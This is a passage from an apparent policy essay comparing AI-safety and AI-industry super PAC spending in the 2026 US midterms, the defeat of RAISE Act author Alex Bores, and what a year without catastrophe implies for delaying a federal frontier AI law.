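| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal rules |
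| Spent on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| New York primary with Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The safety side outspent the industry side and was already ahead in late June, at nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). But it had less money in reserve. In July, safety groups were still far behind in fundraising, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

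Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that in races where the money could have changed the result, most of what crypto and AI super-PACs spent went to losers. The AI super-PACs' largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so her defeat may reflect the national mood more than the effect of AI money.

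The industry's best result was the defeat of Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. Leicht had predicted it, mostly because Bores was one of many candidates. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported in November 2025 that early attacks on Bores had boosted his campaign. After his defeat, Calvin said that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not much fear, according to Encode. Carson called the loss a "tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory". Both men work for the side that lost, but later events partly supported their view. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that the AI super-PACs were changing their tactics by October because of a backlash from both parties. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of giving a further $25 million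 to Leading the Future's network, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cited the New York Times.

Leicht's prediction of isolation failed for this election. Unions and child safety groups were still signing letters and petitions beside AI safety groups in the summer of 2026, and candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" after the June primaries, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leicht himself had doubts about the industry's money within a week of making the prediction. He wrote that the crypto industry's methods would be hard to repeat because voters care far more about AI than about crypto. But he reports in *The Flood* that the spending did lead congressional leaders to encourage members to take no position on AI. If members still avoid taking a position after the election, that will hurt any frontier bill.

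### What one quiet year can prove

From January to early December 2026, there was no catastrophe that a federal frontier law would clearly have prevented. This is weak evidence that waiting was safe. Suppose one person put the chance of such a catastrophe during the year at 2 percent and another put it at 0.2 percent. The probability of a year without one was 98 percent on the first estimate and 99.8 percent on the second. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the second a probability of about 50.5 percent, up from 50 percent.

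Nobody could have counted on the election result in autumn 2025 either. If Republicans had kept both chambers, Scalise's demand might still be the starting point for talks, and Trahan would have had less reason to ask for a floor. People who refused a deal in 2025 were gambling. Judging that gamble requires knowing the odds they faced at the time, and one favourable result is weak evidence of those odds.

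It is also unclear whether refusing caused the better offers. The safety groups' resistance probably helped, since the July bill fixed several things they had complained about. But Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and voters' dislike of data centres also pushed legislators toward regulation, and would have done so even if the groups had stayed silent. If Congress had passed a weak law in 2025, the same events might have led it to strengthen that law, or members might have decided they had already dealt with AI.

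The next year will be more informative. If Congress passes a law with a floor in 2027 and it is working before dangerous AI arrives, the people who waited will have got more federal protection than Ball offered in 2025 and kept the states' powers. If the chance to pass a law ends when the presidential primaries begin, and none has passed, the country will enter 2028 with three state frontier laws and whatever else the states have added.
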